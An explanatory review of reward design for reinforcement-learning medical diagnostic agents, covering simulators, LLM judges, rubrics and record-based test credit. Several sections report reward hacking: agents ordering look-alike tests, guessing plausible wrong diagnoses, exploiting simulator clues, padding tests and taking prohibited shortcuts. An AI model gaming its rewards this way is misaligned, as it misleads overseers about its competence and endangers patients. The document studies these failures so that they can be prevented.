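A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a case when every attempt gets the same score, so developers have a reason to give near misses partial credit. *MedAction* tried this with embeddings, which turn phrases into lists of numbers so that software can measure how close their meanings are. Tests earned partial credit for resembling one in the case report, and diagnoses for resembling the reference diagnosis.

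This consistently led to reward hacking. The agent learned to order tests that resembled the documented ones but answered different diagnostic questions. It also settled quickly on wrong diagnoses in the right organ system. The researchers give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A wrong answer can earn a higher average reward than one that is sometimes right. Suppose, for example, that an agent can name a specific disease that is right 30% of the time and has a similarity of 0.4 to the reference when wrong. Its average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If a typical disease of the same organ always has a similarity of 0.6, the agent earns more by naming that disease every time, even if it is never right.

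*MedAction* therefore scores the diagnosis as either right or wrong. It still uses embeddings to find candidate matches for a requested test, but a language model then determines whether a candidate is the same test as the one requested.

A generous definition of "correct" can also reward partly correct answers. Zhan and colleagues give full training credit when the agent names the right disease but omits or misstates its subtype, cause or stage, so the agent gains little from being exact. Its accuracy is 37.1% by this standard and 15.3% when every detail must match. There is no sign that reinforcement learning made the problem worse, since about 36% of accepted diagnoses were fully exact before it and 41% after.

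### What "unavailable" gives away

SDBench's early trials showed that an agent can infer from a reply of "not available" that a test wasn't part of the original work-up. Similarly, if it requests an unusual antibody test and gets a result, it can infer that someone probably suspected the disease, even if the result is negative.

*MedAction* still uses such replies. Its simulator gives equipment maintenance or a lack of specialized staff as the reason, which in a hospital would reveal nothing about the patient's disease. But the agent trained by reinforcement learning is told that "UNAVAILABLE" means the test is "not part of this case's workup". The prompt for the main experiments goes further and tells the model to treat missing key tests as a reason to consider other diagnoses. Following that advice helps in the simulator but would be a mistake in a clinic where the scanner is broken. *MedAction*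 doesn't measure how much of its agents' accuracy comes from this clue.

A simulator can also answer a question that the agent didn't ask. In the Kaposi sarcoma case, the pathology model requested "molecular testing" and named only general laboratory methods. The simulator, whose prompt includes the correct diagnosis, returned a positive result for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma. The model, which had mentioned neither the virus nor the disease, then gave the correct diagnosis. Scoring only accuracy gives the model credit for a finding that the simulator chose. SDBench's rule that the agent must name a specific test guards against this.

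### Invented test results

Inventing missing results, as SDBench does, hides which tests the doctors ordered, but the invented results may be inconsistent. *Learning What Matters*, by Li, Shung and Stadie, documents this in the simulator for their SIFT project. The simulator is a language model that has the patient's record and the correct diagnosis, and it often makes up a result when the record has none.

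In one case, a 22-year-old man had swallowed mercury. His record contained a single measurement, 44 micrograms per liter in urine collected over 24 hours. Across 16 runs, the agent ordered a blood mercury level, which wasn't in the record, and the simulator invented results ranging from 2.3 to 185 micrograms per liter. It described the lowest as normal and the highest as requiring immediate treatment. In one run, it returned the urine value as a blood result.

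Such differences can change the diagnosis. Another patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, and the record included an MRI of the bile ducts but no CT scan. The agent ordered a CT in four runs, and the simulator declined once and invented a report the other three times. Two of the reports stated there were no gallstones, and the agent reached the wrong diagnosis in both runs. The third didn't rule out gallstones, and the agent got the diagnosis right.

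This is a particular problem under GRPO, because two attempts that order the same CT can get opposite advantages depending on which made-up result the simulator generates. If the made-up results vary at random, the effect averages out over many attempts and mainly slows learning. A consistent bias would be worse. If a simulator that has the correct diagnosis tends to generate results that confirm it, the agent can propose a disease, order its confirmatory test and learn to treat the result as proof, even though real tests are less reliable. This bias isn't universal, since the simulator in the CT example had the diagnosis and still reported no gallstones.

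Li and colleagues also tried a simulator that refused any test not in the record, but agents received too little information to learn from. SIFT's reward limits the harm from invented results because it gives credit for finding evidence only if that evidence is in the record. But an invented result can still happen to lead to a correct diagnosis, which also earns credit.

The pathology study's simulator bases more of its answers on data. It reuses recorded results where it can, then consults a database of more than 24,000 links between diseases and laboratory markers. Using both sources raised the share of results rated correct from 80.2% to 84.8%. The simulator also drops some low-confidence results at random to imitate failed tests. Recorded results always have the highest confidence, so a missing result may again reveal that the original report didn't include the test.

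### How well judges agree with physicians

Developers usually check a judge by asking physicians to mark some of the same answers. Many report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Source | Judge | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | o3 | 112 diagnoses, marked by physicians | Kappa 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses, 0.87 for physicians' diagnoses |
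| *MedAction* | GPT-4o | 300 work-ups, marked by one clinician | Kappa 0.81 |
| *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* | Three language models | 50 cases, marked by one expert | Kappa 0.72 for first lists, 0.65 for final diagnoses |
| Zhan and colleagues | Eight language models | 139 disputed pairs of diagnoses | Same grade, out of four, for 42% to 55% of pairs |

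Kappa is hard to compare across studies because it tends to be lower when most answers deserve the same mark. The SDBench judge agreed with physicians on 107 of 112 diagnoses (96%), and its kappa for MAI-DxO's diagnoses was 0.70. The *MedAction* judge agreed with its clinician less often, on 91% of work-ups, but had a higher kappa.

The direction of the judge's errors matters more for training, because an agent can exploit a judge that is too lenient but not one that is too strict. In four of the five disagreements on SDBench, the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. The judge in *MedAction* was slightly lenient. It rated the trained model 70% accurate, compared with the clinician's 66%, and it also rated the other two models three or four points higher than the clinician did.

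The figures from Zhan and colleagues, published in October 2026, are the most recent and by far the lowest, but they come from a deliberately hard test. The researchers started with the 200 pairs on which the judges disagreed most, and kept those for which at least two of four raters, including at least one of two physicians, chose the same grade. That shared grade became the reference, which isn't purely human because the other two raters were language models. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used in training, matched the reference grade on 46% of pairs.

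A floor based on medical databases was meant to make the marking more consistent. If the databases treat two names as the same disease or closely related ones, the judge can't grade the match below a set level. On 100 pairs built from one of those databases, the floor cut GPT-4.1-mini's average error in the reward from 0.169 to 0.017. On the disputed pairs, the error barely changed, from 0.334 to 0.321. Because the floor can only raise a grade, it can also make the marking too lenient. It gave two of ten pairs of related but different diseases enough credit to count as correct.

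The choice of judge can change which model scores higher. On 110 English-language pathology cases, one judge found the right diagnosis in 65.5% of DiagAgent's first lists, and another found it in 44.5%. DiagAgent scored higher than the new pathology model with the first judge, but 12 points lower with the second.

A high agreement rate before training doesn't guarantee that the judge will stay accurate, because training can turn a rare answer that the judge wrongly accepts into the agent's usual one. Physicians therefore need to mark the trained agent's answers too.

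The pathology study did this on a small scale, and also evaluated the model with judges other than the one used in training. On final diagnoses, the trained model beat a larger untrained one by 6.8 points according to the automatic judges and by 6 points according to the human expert. The similar margins suggest that the model hadn't simply learned to exploit its training judge, but the expert judged only 50 cases, so 6 points is a difference of three diagnoses.

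## What a process-level rubric is and why it is proposed

When a score is based only on the final diagnosis, a lucky guess earns as much as a careful work-up, even if the judge marks every diagnosis correctly. One proposed remedy is to grade the work-up against a process-level rubric, a list of weighted criteria for what a good work-up of a given case must include or avoid. A judge reads the record of the agent's questions, tests and conclusions and decides whether the agent met each criterion.

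The criteria need to fit the case. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, point out that a patient with shortness of breath and weight gain needs a different consultation from one with three days of shortness of breath, cough and fever. They graded a video-consultation system against a general rubric and case-specific rubrics. The system came close to primary care physicians in several respects on the general rubric, including the quality of its list of possible diagnoses, but the physicians did better overall on the case-specific rubrics.

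### Scoring two work-ups of one case

Many current rubrics follow HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote its criteria and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. A negative criterion describes something the model should not do, so "meeting" it loses points. The score for a case is

score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available.

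In an invented example, a 28-year-old woman has pain in the lower right abdomen, caused by appendicitis. In work-up A, the agent asks whether the pain has moved, then orders a pregnancy test, then a CT scan. In work-up B, it orders the CT scan before the pregnancy test. Both reach the right diagnosis. The order matters because a CT scan exposes a fetus to radiation, and because a pregnancy outside the womb can cause similar pain.

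| Criterion | Points | Work-up A | Work-up B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the pain has moved | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Orders a pregnancy test | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Orders a blood count | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Obtains a scan of the appendix before giving a diagnosis | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Orders a CT scan before ruling out pregnancy | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total (20 available) | | 16 | 5 |
| Score | | 0.80 | 0.25 |

This rubric has no criterion for the diagnosis, so an agent that followed work-up A and then diagnosed kidney stones would still score 0.80. Developers who want to grade both the work-up and the diagnosis can add such a criterion or combine the rubric score with an outcome reward.

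The wording of a criterion affects the score. Suppose the physicians replace the last criterion with a positive one, "rules out pregnancy before ordering a CT scan", worth 8 points. The available total rises to 28, and the same two work-ups score 0.86 and 0.46. *PRBench* (2025), which applies HealthBench's method to law and finance, normalizes some of its scores to reduce this effect. In the example, rescaling the totals so that the lowest possible total is 0 and the highest is 1 gives 0.86 and 0.46 under either wording.

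When penalties outweigh credits, the total is negative. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes raising such scores to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets a conversation score fall below zero and averages it with the rest. The choice would matter in training because a floor at zero can give the same score to an attempt that did nothing and one that did something dangerous. GRPO then gives both the same training signal.

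### How a rubric differs from simpler scores

Some projects use the word "rubric" for a scale that grades only the final diagnosis. *EvoClinician* (2026) has one that runs from 0 to 100 and gives at least 90 for the correct disease and 70 to 89 for the right family of diseases without the necessary detail. Both work-ups in the example would get at least 90.

Counting the tests that match the hospital record checks which tests an agent chose, but not their order or the reasons for them. If the record lists a blood count, a pregnancy test and a CT scan, both work-ups have an F1 score of 0.80, because each contains two of those three tests and no others. Chen and colleagues use fixed rules to compute examination coverage, which is a similar comparison. Such counts take little work because the record already exists, whereas somebody has to write a rubric.

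A cost penalty can even rank the two the wrong way round. Zhang (2026), in *MEDEVOEVAL*, scores simulated outpatient visits with

utility = 0.6 × outcome − 0.2 × (turns / 10) − 0.1 × (tests / 3) − 0.1 × (share of tests that returned nothing).

If both work-ups earn the same outcome score, B scores 0.02 higher overall because it skipped the question about the pain. The formula reflects differences in effort that accuracy does not reflect, but it has no term for whether a question was worth asking.

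Unlike a plain outcome reward, a process score can credit a justified refusal to diagnose. *ResidencyRL* (2026) rates diagnostic reasoning from 1 to 5. An agent scores 4 or 5 if it correctly recognizes that a remote consultation can't settle the diagnosis and refers the patient for an in-person examination.

### From mathematics to medicine

In earlier work on mathematics, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers (outcome feedback) with feedback on reasoning steps (process feedback). The two led to similar accuracy on grade-school problems, but getting the reasoning steps right required process feedback or something that approximated it. The paper suggests outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for most others. By that rule, diagnosis calls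 for process feedback, because the final diagnosis is an incomplete measure of care even when it is marked perfectly.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions, and people labelled about 800,000 of the steps as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answers were correct. Each reward model then picked the solution it rated highest from many for each test problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, clearly more than the model trained on final answers.

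The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, training both models on the same solutions. The large step-trained model labelled these solutions in place of humans, and step feedback again worked better. One reason is that answer checking counts a solution as a good example even when it reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. But the researchers only used the reward models to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A model trained on step scores might learn to exploit them.

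Medicine also lacks the clearly right or wrong steps that made this labelling possible. A line of algebra is right or wrong whatever comes next, but a blood count is only more or less worth ordering. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's single action is not clear-cut, and that developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. Rubrics get around this by having physicians decide beforehand what a case calls for.

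HealthBench brought physician-written criteria to a large medical benchmark, but Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *CliniCARE-Bench* that it mainly tests how a model responds to information already in the conversation. Later rubrics also cover evidence gathering, and their designers define a usable criterion more explicitly. Shah and colleagues require that a rater can verify each criterion from the recording alone, that failing to meet it could plausibly change the patient's assessment or care, and that doctors with different styles can all meet it. They also separate non-negotiable safety steps from flexible ones, such as how much counselling to give.

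### How physicians built DiagBench

The most detailed rubrics for diagnostic agents in this literature come from DiagBench, a benchmark Qiu and colleagues built to test DiagAgent and other models. Its 2,257 cases come from published case reports, transcribed medical records, a synthetic data set and the hospital database that also supplied DiagAgent's training cases.

For the rubrics, the researchers drew 100 cases from each source. Two physicians independently read each case, including the full reference work-up, and wrote the criteria they considered critical. A third checked that the criteria were clear and covered the whole diagnostic process. The team excluded cases with too few usable criteria, which left 399 cases with 3,318 criteria, about eight per case. A fourth physician gave each criterion a weight from 0 to 10.

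No criterion has a negative weight, so the score is the share of available points that the agent earned. The agent gets credit for restraint only if there are points for it. For a patient with an infected leg, for example, the agent could earn 10 points for identifying cellulitis (a skin infection), 8 for ordering a wound culture at the right time and 6 for stopping once blood cultures were negative. DiagAgent earned 49 of the 54 points. It did not earn the 3 points for considering antibiotic resistance or the 2 for considering a blood clot.

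GPT-4o applies the criteria. In a check of 100 decisions, it agreed with the majority of three physicians 96% of the time. Each physician agreed with that majority 85% of the time on average, and one agreed with GPT-4o on 62 of the 100 decisions. GPT-4o can therefore agree with the majority at a high rate even when individual physicians disagree about whether an agent met a criterion.

Hindsight can also distort the criteria. The physicians who wrote them knew how each case had ended, so a test that proved decisive could look essential from the start. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) tries to prevent this. Raters scoring a model's summary of the patient's problem may consider only information available before the decision point, and may not require the model to know undisclosed findings or the eventual diagnosis.

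### What accuracy hides

The table compares DiagAgent with Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, on cases from outside DiagAgent's training hospital.

| Measure | DiagAgent | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63.84% | 60.12% |
| Rubric score (out of 100) | 50.27 | 39.07 |
| Average turns | 6.88 | 3.72 |
| Share of reference tests that the agent ordered | 57% | 33% |
| Share of the agent's tests that were in the reference set | 26% | 37% |
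| F1 score for tests (out of 100) | 33.63 | 31.43 |

The two are less than 4 points apart on accuracy but more than 11 apart on the rubric. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude they work about equally well, although DiagAgent's work-ups contained much more of what the physicians wanted to see. The comparison isn't exact, because the accuracy figures cover 1,507 cases and the rubric scores cover only 300 of them.

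Part of DiagAgent's lead on the rubric probably comes from ordering more tests. It took almost twice as many turns, and about three-quarters of its tests were not in the reference set. Without negative weights, an extra test can earn points and seldom loses any. The F1 score does penalize extra tests, and DiagAgent's lead on F1 is smaller, at about 2 points. The rubrics also give points for naming the right disease, so DiagAgent's slightly higher accuracy adds to its rubric score.

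Rubric scores are harder to compare between sets of cases than accuracy is. On cases from its training hospital, DiagAgent was almost as accurate as elsewhere, at 62.67%, but its rubric score was only 32.86. This is likely because the hospital's cases come from emergency and intensive care, where physicians would give points for urgent treatment. Qiu and colleagues attribute the agent's modest rubric scores in general to such criteria.

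Negative criteria allow a more direct test of whether correct answers rest on bad methods. The agents in *CliniCARE-Bench* audit existing hospital records instead of diagnosing new patients. One task is to decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each of 25 such tasks, clinicians listed required steps and prohibited shortcuts, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. The judge receives a log of everything the agent did and credits a step only if the log shows it.

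Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems, whose verdicts were correct in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When they counted only correct verdicts that involved no prohibited shortcut, the figures fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the ranking changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 72.7% to 57.9%, so about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less accurate than Claude Sonnet 5 (73.2% against 73.9%) but scored higher when verdicts involving shortcuts did not count (67.5% against 65.6%). GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the systems tested, and it had the smallest drop, so small differences in this ranking deserve some caution.

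### A correct diagnosis without emergency care

In one DiagBench case, a woman arrived at hospital with sudden abdominal pain and dangerously low blood pressure, and a first scan showed fluid in her abdomen. DiagAgent ordered a pregnancy test, a pelvic ultrasound, a blood count and a clotting test, and correctly concluded that an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) had ruptured. The case raises the question of what a rubric for a diagnostic agent should cover.

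The agent earned 10 points for the diagnosis and 21 more for its handling of imaging, its list of alternative diagnoses and its explanations. It earned nothing on two criteria worth a combined 19 points. The first required it to propose giving fluids, calling the surgical team and moving the patient to the operating room without waiting for more tests. The second required specific treatment of shock from blood loss, including a transfusion.

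For the most part, this is a mismatch between the rubric and the task. The agent's instructions allowed it only to request one more test or give a diagnosis at each turn. It could have mentioned surgery in its written reasons, but it could not call a surgeon or do several things at once. Qiu and colleagues say that treatment was outside the agent's intended scope. Developers could add an action for emergency care or exclude emergency-care criteria from the total. The 19 points are weak evidence of the agent's ability to diagnose, but they are a fair warning to anyone who might use it alone in an emergency department.

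The judge also seems to have missed a possible fault in the work-up. One criterion, worth 8 points, required the agent to recognize that more imaging should not delay surgery in an unstable patient. The judge awarded all 8, even though the agent had ordered a pelvic ultrasound after the positive pregnancy test. In the same case, the agent lost points for not doing something it had no proper way to do.

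### The argument for rubrics and its assumptions

Rubrics are meant to fill the gaps in an outcome reward. The argument is that physicians can write down what a good work-up contains, a judge can check an agent's work-up against that description, and an agent trained on the resulting scores should learn to work that way. Each step depends on an assumption that could fail.

Whoever writes the criteria assumes that physicians broadly agree on what a case requires, and that departures from the list are mistakes. This is often reasonable for safety steps, but elsewhere there may be several good work-ups, and a list based on one of them penalizes the others. Qiu and colleagues raise a related objection. They see an advantage in reinforcement learning because an agent can learn without direct supervision of its steps and may find better strategies than those doctors now use. A rubric based on current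 practice would mark such strategies down. Their experiments didn't produce any, so this remains a hope, but it is a reason to keep giving the final diagnosis some weight in the score.

Checking the criteria requires a reliable judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge on 29,511 pairs of a response and a HealthBench criterion that physicians had also marked. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the physicians, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. A good judge therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but even physicians disagree substantially about whether a response meets a criterion.

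Specialist work can be harder to mark. In *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital, a general-purpose judge gave the same rating as specialists on a 1-to-5 scale only 22.5% of the time. Evaluators that the researchers trained for this purpose reached a weighted agreement of 0.944, compared with 0.677 for the general-purpose judge. The section "How rubrics are gamed in turn" covers how reliable judges remain once an agent trains against them.

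Supporters also expect models to learn faster with rubrics, because a rubric can credit a sensible test in a failed attempt and withhold credit from a lucky guess. In mathematics, step labels were useful because they showed where the error was. A rubric has that advantage only if the training software assigns each point to the step that earned it, which standard GRPO doesn't do.

The last assumption is that meeting the criteria improves care, and isn't just a habit of good doctors. The psychiatric study gives some reason to doubt this. Human experts identified the right disorder in 83% of cases but averaged 2.54 out of 5 for diagnostic rigour, while QwQ-32B, an open-weight language model, identified the right disorder in 26% and averaged 3.14. The experts may have written down less of their reasoning, in which case the rating partly measures how much a doctor or model writes.

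## Rewarding useful steps during training

Physicians wrote rubrics for 399 cases in DiagBench, but DiagAgent trained on 15,324. Writing rubrics for that many cases would take physicians years, so developers usually compute process rewards from existing material, above all the patient's record. The record shows which tests the doctors ordered and what they found, and software can compare an agent's work-up with it.

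Three projects use the record to assign credit in different ways. DiagAgent gets credit for any test on a list drawn from the record. In *MedAction*, a listed test earns credit only if the agent's leading diagnosis is no further from the correct one after it. SIFT, by Li and colleagues, credits findings instead of tests, and gives more credit to those that matter more to the diagnosis. All three add this credit into one total per attempt and train with GRPO, so a pointless test in a high-scoring attempt still becomes more likely.

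### Credit for recorded tests

DiagAgent's reward, as described earlier, is

reward = 1 for a correct diagnosis + 0.5 × F1 + 0.1 for finishing within 12 turns.

The F1 score compares the agent's tests with a reference set drawn from the full record. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, picked the recorded tests that were most informative about the final diagnosis and left out routine ones. The agent therefore gets credit for matching tests chosen in hindsight.

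The F1 score is lenient towards extra tests. If the agent has ordered n tests and m of them are among the r tests in the reference set, F1 is 2m / (n + r). Ordering one more test, with probability p of being in the set, raises the expected score if

p > m / (n + r),

which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.44, about what DiagAgent reached on cases from its training hospital, a test is worth trying if it has more than a 22% chance of being on the list. This helps explain why about three-quarters of the tests it ordered on cases from elsewhere were outside the reference set.

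Qiu and colleagues compared this reward, which also gives credit for tests, with one for a correct diagnosis alone. They first trained each model to imitate 1,000 selected cases, then trained separate copies with each reward. The table shows results for two of the three models on 750 cases from the hospital that supplied the training data. The figures come from the paper's results table because the text gives slightly different ones.

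| Model and training | Turns | Share of reference tests ordered | Share of ordered tests in the reference set | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: none | 1.97 | 9% | 18% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: imitation | 8.36 | 47% | 33% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: imitation, then diagnosis only | 4.46 | 34% | 37% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: imitation, then diagnosis and tests | 5.45 | 47% | 46% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: imitation | 9.03 | 48% | 32% | 32% |
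| Llama-3.1-8B: imitation, then diagnosis only | 5.15 | 37% | 37% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: imitation, then diagnosis and tests | 5.73 | 43% | 40% | 53% |

Rewarding only the diagnosis nearly halved the length of the 7-billion-parameter model's work-ups. The share of reference tests it ordered fell from 47% to 34%, but its accuracy rose by 24 percentage points. Adding credit for tests brought the share back to 47%, in about three fewer turns than after imitation training, and accuracy barely changed. In the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, accuracy was 63% with the test credit and 58% without it. This is the study's best sign that the credit improves diagnosis, although the confidence intervals overlap.

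Copying the doctors' tests was not enough by itself to make diagnoses accurate. When the 7-billion-parameter model imitated all the training cases instead of 1,000 of them, it ordered 51% of the reference tests but got only 45% of the diagnoses right.

### Why the work-ups got shorter

The 0.1 turn bonus gave the agent no reason to stop at four turns instead of eight, because it was the same for finishing in three turns as in twelve. It could, however, discourage work-ups that ran past the limit. It is unclear whether the bonus stayed on in the diagnosis-only run, which the paper describes as "optimising diagnosis accuracy only".

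More likely, the agent had learned to order more tests than it could use. Feng and colleagues' experiments showed that language models sometimes handle extra findings badly, so an agent may be right more often if it stops sooner. The simulator, which has the true diagnosis, may also make short work-ups look better than they are, because one well-chosen test may do more to settle the diagnosis than it would in a hospital. Qiu and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

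The shorter work-ups amount to under-testing if the missing tests would have ruled out a dangerous alternative rather than only confirmed an obvious diagnosis. The comparison has no separate figures for dangerous diseases, so it can't show which kind of test was missing.

### Credit only if the diagnosis gets no worse

A list of recorded tests is a weaker standard when the cases come from published reports, as they do in *MedAction*. A report may include tests that doctors ordered to manage the disease after diagnosing it. It may also omit sensible tests, which the simulator then marks as unavailable. An agent rewarded only for overlap with the list learns to order the tests in the report, whether or not the results help with the diagnosis.

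The simple version of the reward, known as the Jaccard overlap, is

overlap = tests on both lists / tests on either list.

The stricter version removes a test from the numerator if the agent's diagnosis moves further from the true one after the result. The agent has to state its best current diagnosis at every turn, and the training software measures the distance from the true diagnosis as the number of links between the two in PrimeKG, a large network of medical knowledge.

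Suppose the report of an appendicitis case lists a blood count, a urine test, an ultrasound and a CT scan, and the agent orders the blood count, a thyroid test and the CT scan. The two lists share two of five distinct tests, so the simple overlap is 0.40. Now suppose the agent suspected appendicitis at first, switched to a kidney infection after the blood count, and returned to appendicitis after the CT scan. The blood count loses its credit, and the score drops to 0.20.

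The rule doesn't require the diagnosis to improve. An agent that is right from the start has no room for improvement, and the researchers were concerned that rewarding only progress would encourage the agent to keep changing its mind. The full reward is

reward = 1 for a correct diagnosis + test credit (at most 0.4) − 0.02 × repetition + 0.1 × valid format.

The repetition penalty is there because the agent sometimes ordered the same test again under another name. The ceiling of 0.4 keeps the test credit from outweighing the diagnosis and limits the incentive to order every test on the list. The training cases have about 5.4 recorded tests each, so an agent that orders only recorded tests typically reaches the ceiling with its third test.

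The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, with each kind of test credit. They measured accuracy on MedR-Bench, an existing set of published cases, and on 300 rare-disease cases of their own.

| Test credit | Accuracy on MedR-Bench | Accuracy on rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Simple overlap | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Only if the diagnosis gets no worse | 0.77 | 0.73 |

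Most of the gain came from giving any credit for tests. The stricter rule added 0.02 on one set and nothing on the other, and the final agent's accuracy varied by about that much between evaluation runs. The researchers chose the ceiling of 0.4 because it worked best on MedR-Bench, which may inflate the result there.

Test credit raised accuracy more here than it did for DiagAgent's 7-billion-parameter model. This may be because DiagAgent's simulator returns a result for any test, whereas this one has results only for the tests in the report. The agent therefore learns from the overlap credit which tests have results in the simulator, and some of the gain may not carry over to a hospital.

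### Fewer wrong turns, or fewer changes of mind?

The stricter rule had a much larger effect on how the diagnosis changed during the work-up. The agent's leading diagnosis moved further from the truth after 15.2% of tests with simple overlap, compared with 4.6% with the stricter rule.

However, the share of tests after which the diagnosis improved was almost the same, at 34.7% and 35.1%. The fall in tests after which it got worse was instead matched by a rise, from about 50% to 60%, in tests that left it equally far from the truth. The agent may have become better at resisting misleading results, or it may have learned to keep its stated diagnosis steady, because a recorded test earns full credit when nothing changes. The similar accuracy doesn't settle which happened. Since the reward directly penalizes moves away from the truth, a fall in such moves is weaker evidence of better reasoning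 than an improvement on an independent measure would be.

The researchers also used the same distance measure to help select the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. They kept the promising early parts of some failed work-ups, rather than only work-ups that ended in the right diagnosis, and removed steps where the diagnosis changed for no apparent reason. With the same training format, this raised final accuracy on MedR-Bench from 0.75 to 0.77 for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 0.64 to 0.69 for a 9-billion-parameter model.

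On 100 of the rare-disease cases, the fully trained agent averaged 4.14 turns and $1,011 of tests at US Medicare prices, compared with 3.02 turns and $841 for the untrained model. Training also raised accuracy from 46% to 70%. OpenAI's o3-mini took about as many turns as the trained agent but spent $1,162 and was right in 62% of cases. Training lengthened work-ups overall, but *MedAction* gives no test counts for the run without test credit, so it isn't clear how much the credit contributed.

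### The same tests for every patient

An agent can also order a reasonable number of tests without adapting them to the patient. In *MedAction*, the agent tended to settle on a few templates and order the same common panels whatever the patient's symptoms, unless the training included an entropy term. This term is a small bonus for keeping several possible next words likely, so that the model keeps trying alternatives. It is unrelated to the credit that Murphy and Saenz gave in their experiments for reducing uncertainty about the patient.

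This failure resembles guessing the most common disease. A blood count appears in many case reports, so it earns overlap credit for many patients even if the agent ignores their symptoms. Once every attempt at a case orders the same panel, GRPO can't correct this. The researchers report that an entropy coefficient of 0.001 was enough to prevent the collapse, but they give no figures for how often it happened or how much it reduced accuracy.

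The average number of tests wouldn't reveal such a collapse, and average overlap might not either. A more direct check is to compare the tests the agent orders for patients with very different complaints. Giving partial credit for similar tests isn't a remedy, since it led to reward hacking in the same project.

### Weighting findings by importance

SIFT's reward depends on what the tests reveal. Before training, software splits each patient's record into single findings, such as one laboratory value or one observation on a scan. GPT-5.1, which also sees the true diagnosis, scores each finding from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (close to decisive). Li and colleagues then calculate

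recall = total score of the findings uncovered / total score of all findings in the record.

In one of their cases, a 76-year-old man was vomiting bile because a gallstone had passed into the small intestine and blocked it. The 12 findings in the record are worth 16 points in total. The CT findings account for 12 points, including 3 for the abnormal passage between the gallbladder and the intestine. Endoscopy adds 4, including 3 for seeing the stone. Normal liver tests score 0. An agent that orders only the CT scan therefore has a recall of 0.75.

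The full reward is

reward = correct × (0.5 + recall) + η × recall − 0.05 × steps / 7,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The setting η gives credit for evidence even when the diagnosis is wrong, but it was zero in the main runs except for one model on rare diseases, where it was 0.2. With η at zero, the reward measures how well the evidence supports a correct answer and, unlike DiagAgent's, gives nothing for a good work-up that ends in a wrong one.

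SIFT's penalty for each step is very small. In the gallstone case, a correct diagnosis after the CT scan scores 1.25 before the penalty. Adding the endoscopy raises this to 1.50 and adds only 0.007 to the penalty. Hospital records in the study contain 131 findings on average, about 16 of which have a score above 0. If the diagnosis is correct, even the least important of those 16 would add at least about three times the penalty for a step. An agent that is already sure of the diagnosis can therefore raise its score by ordering more tests to confirm it, and the main restraint is the limit of seven turns.

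The scoring also undervalues tests that rule something out. GPT-5.1 rates each finding by how much it helps confirm the known answer, so findings that count against the true diagnosis score 0, as do most normal results. For the young woman with appendicitis in the previous section, a negative pregnancy test would probably earn nothing, although the rubric gave 3 points for ordering it.

### What the SIFT experiments compared

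Li and colleagues report that SIFT raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 34.9% to 39.5% on rare diseases and from 48.0% to 54.1% on hospital cases. Kimi-K2.5, a larger open-weight model, improved from 37.8% to 42.4% and from 56.8% to 61.3%. The test sets contain 81 and 75 cases, so each gain amounts to three to five more correct diagnoses. The gains are measured against the untrained models, so they don't separate the effect of weighting the evidence from that of reinforcement learning in general.

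Another experiment tested evidence-gathering separately from diagnosis. Four versions of Qwen3-32B worked up the 81 rare-disease cases, and GPT-5.1 made every diagnosis from the evidence they collected. One version was untrained, two were trained with SIFT, and one was trained with equal credit for every finding, important or not. The equal-credit version uncovered more of the record, but also more irrelevant findings, and its evidence led to fewer correct diagnoses than SIFT's.

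The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to these 324 work-ups to see which features predicted a correct diagnosis.

| Feature of the work-up | Coefficient | p-value | Change in the odds of a correct diagnosis for a rise of 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uncovered findings that score 3 | 9.16 | below 0.001 | × 2.5 |
| Share of uncovered findings that score 0 | −1.71 | 0.107 | × 0.84 |
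| Share of the whole record uncovered | 1.48 | 0.077 | × 1.16 |

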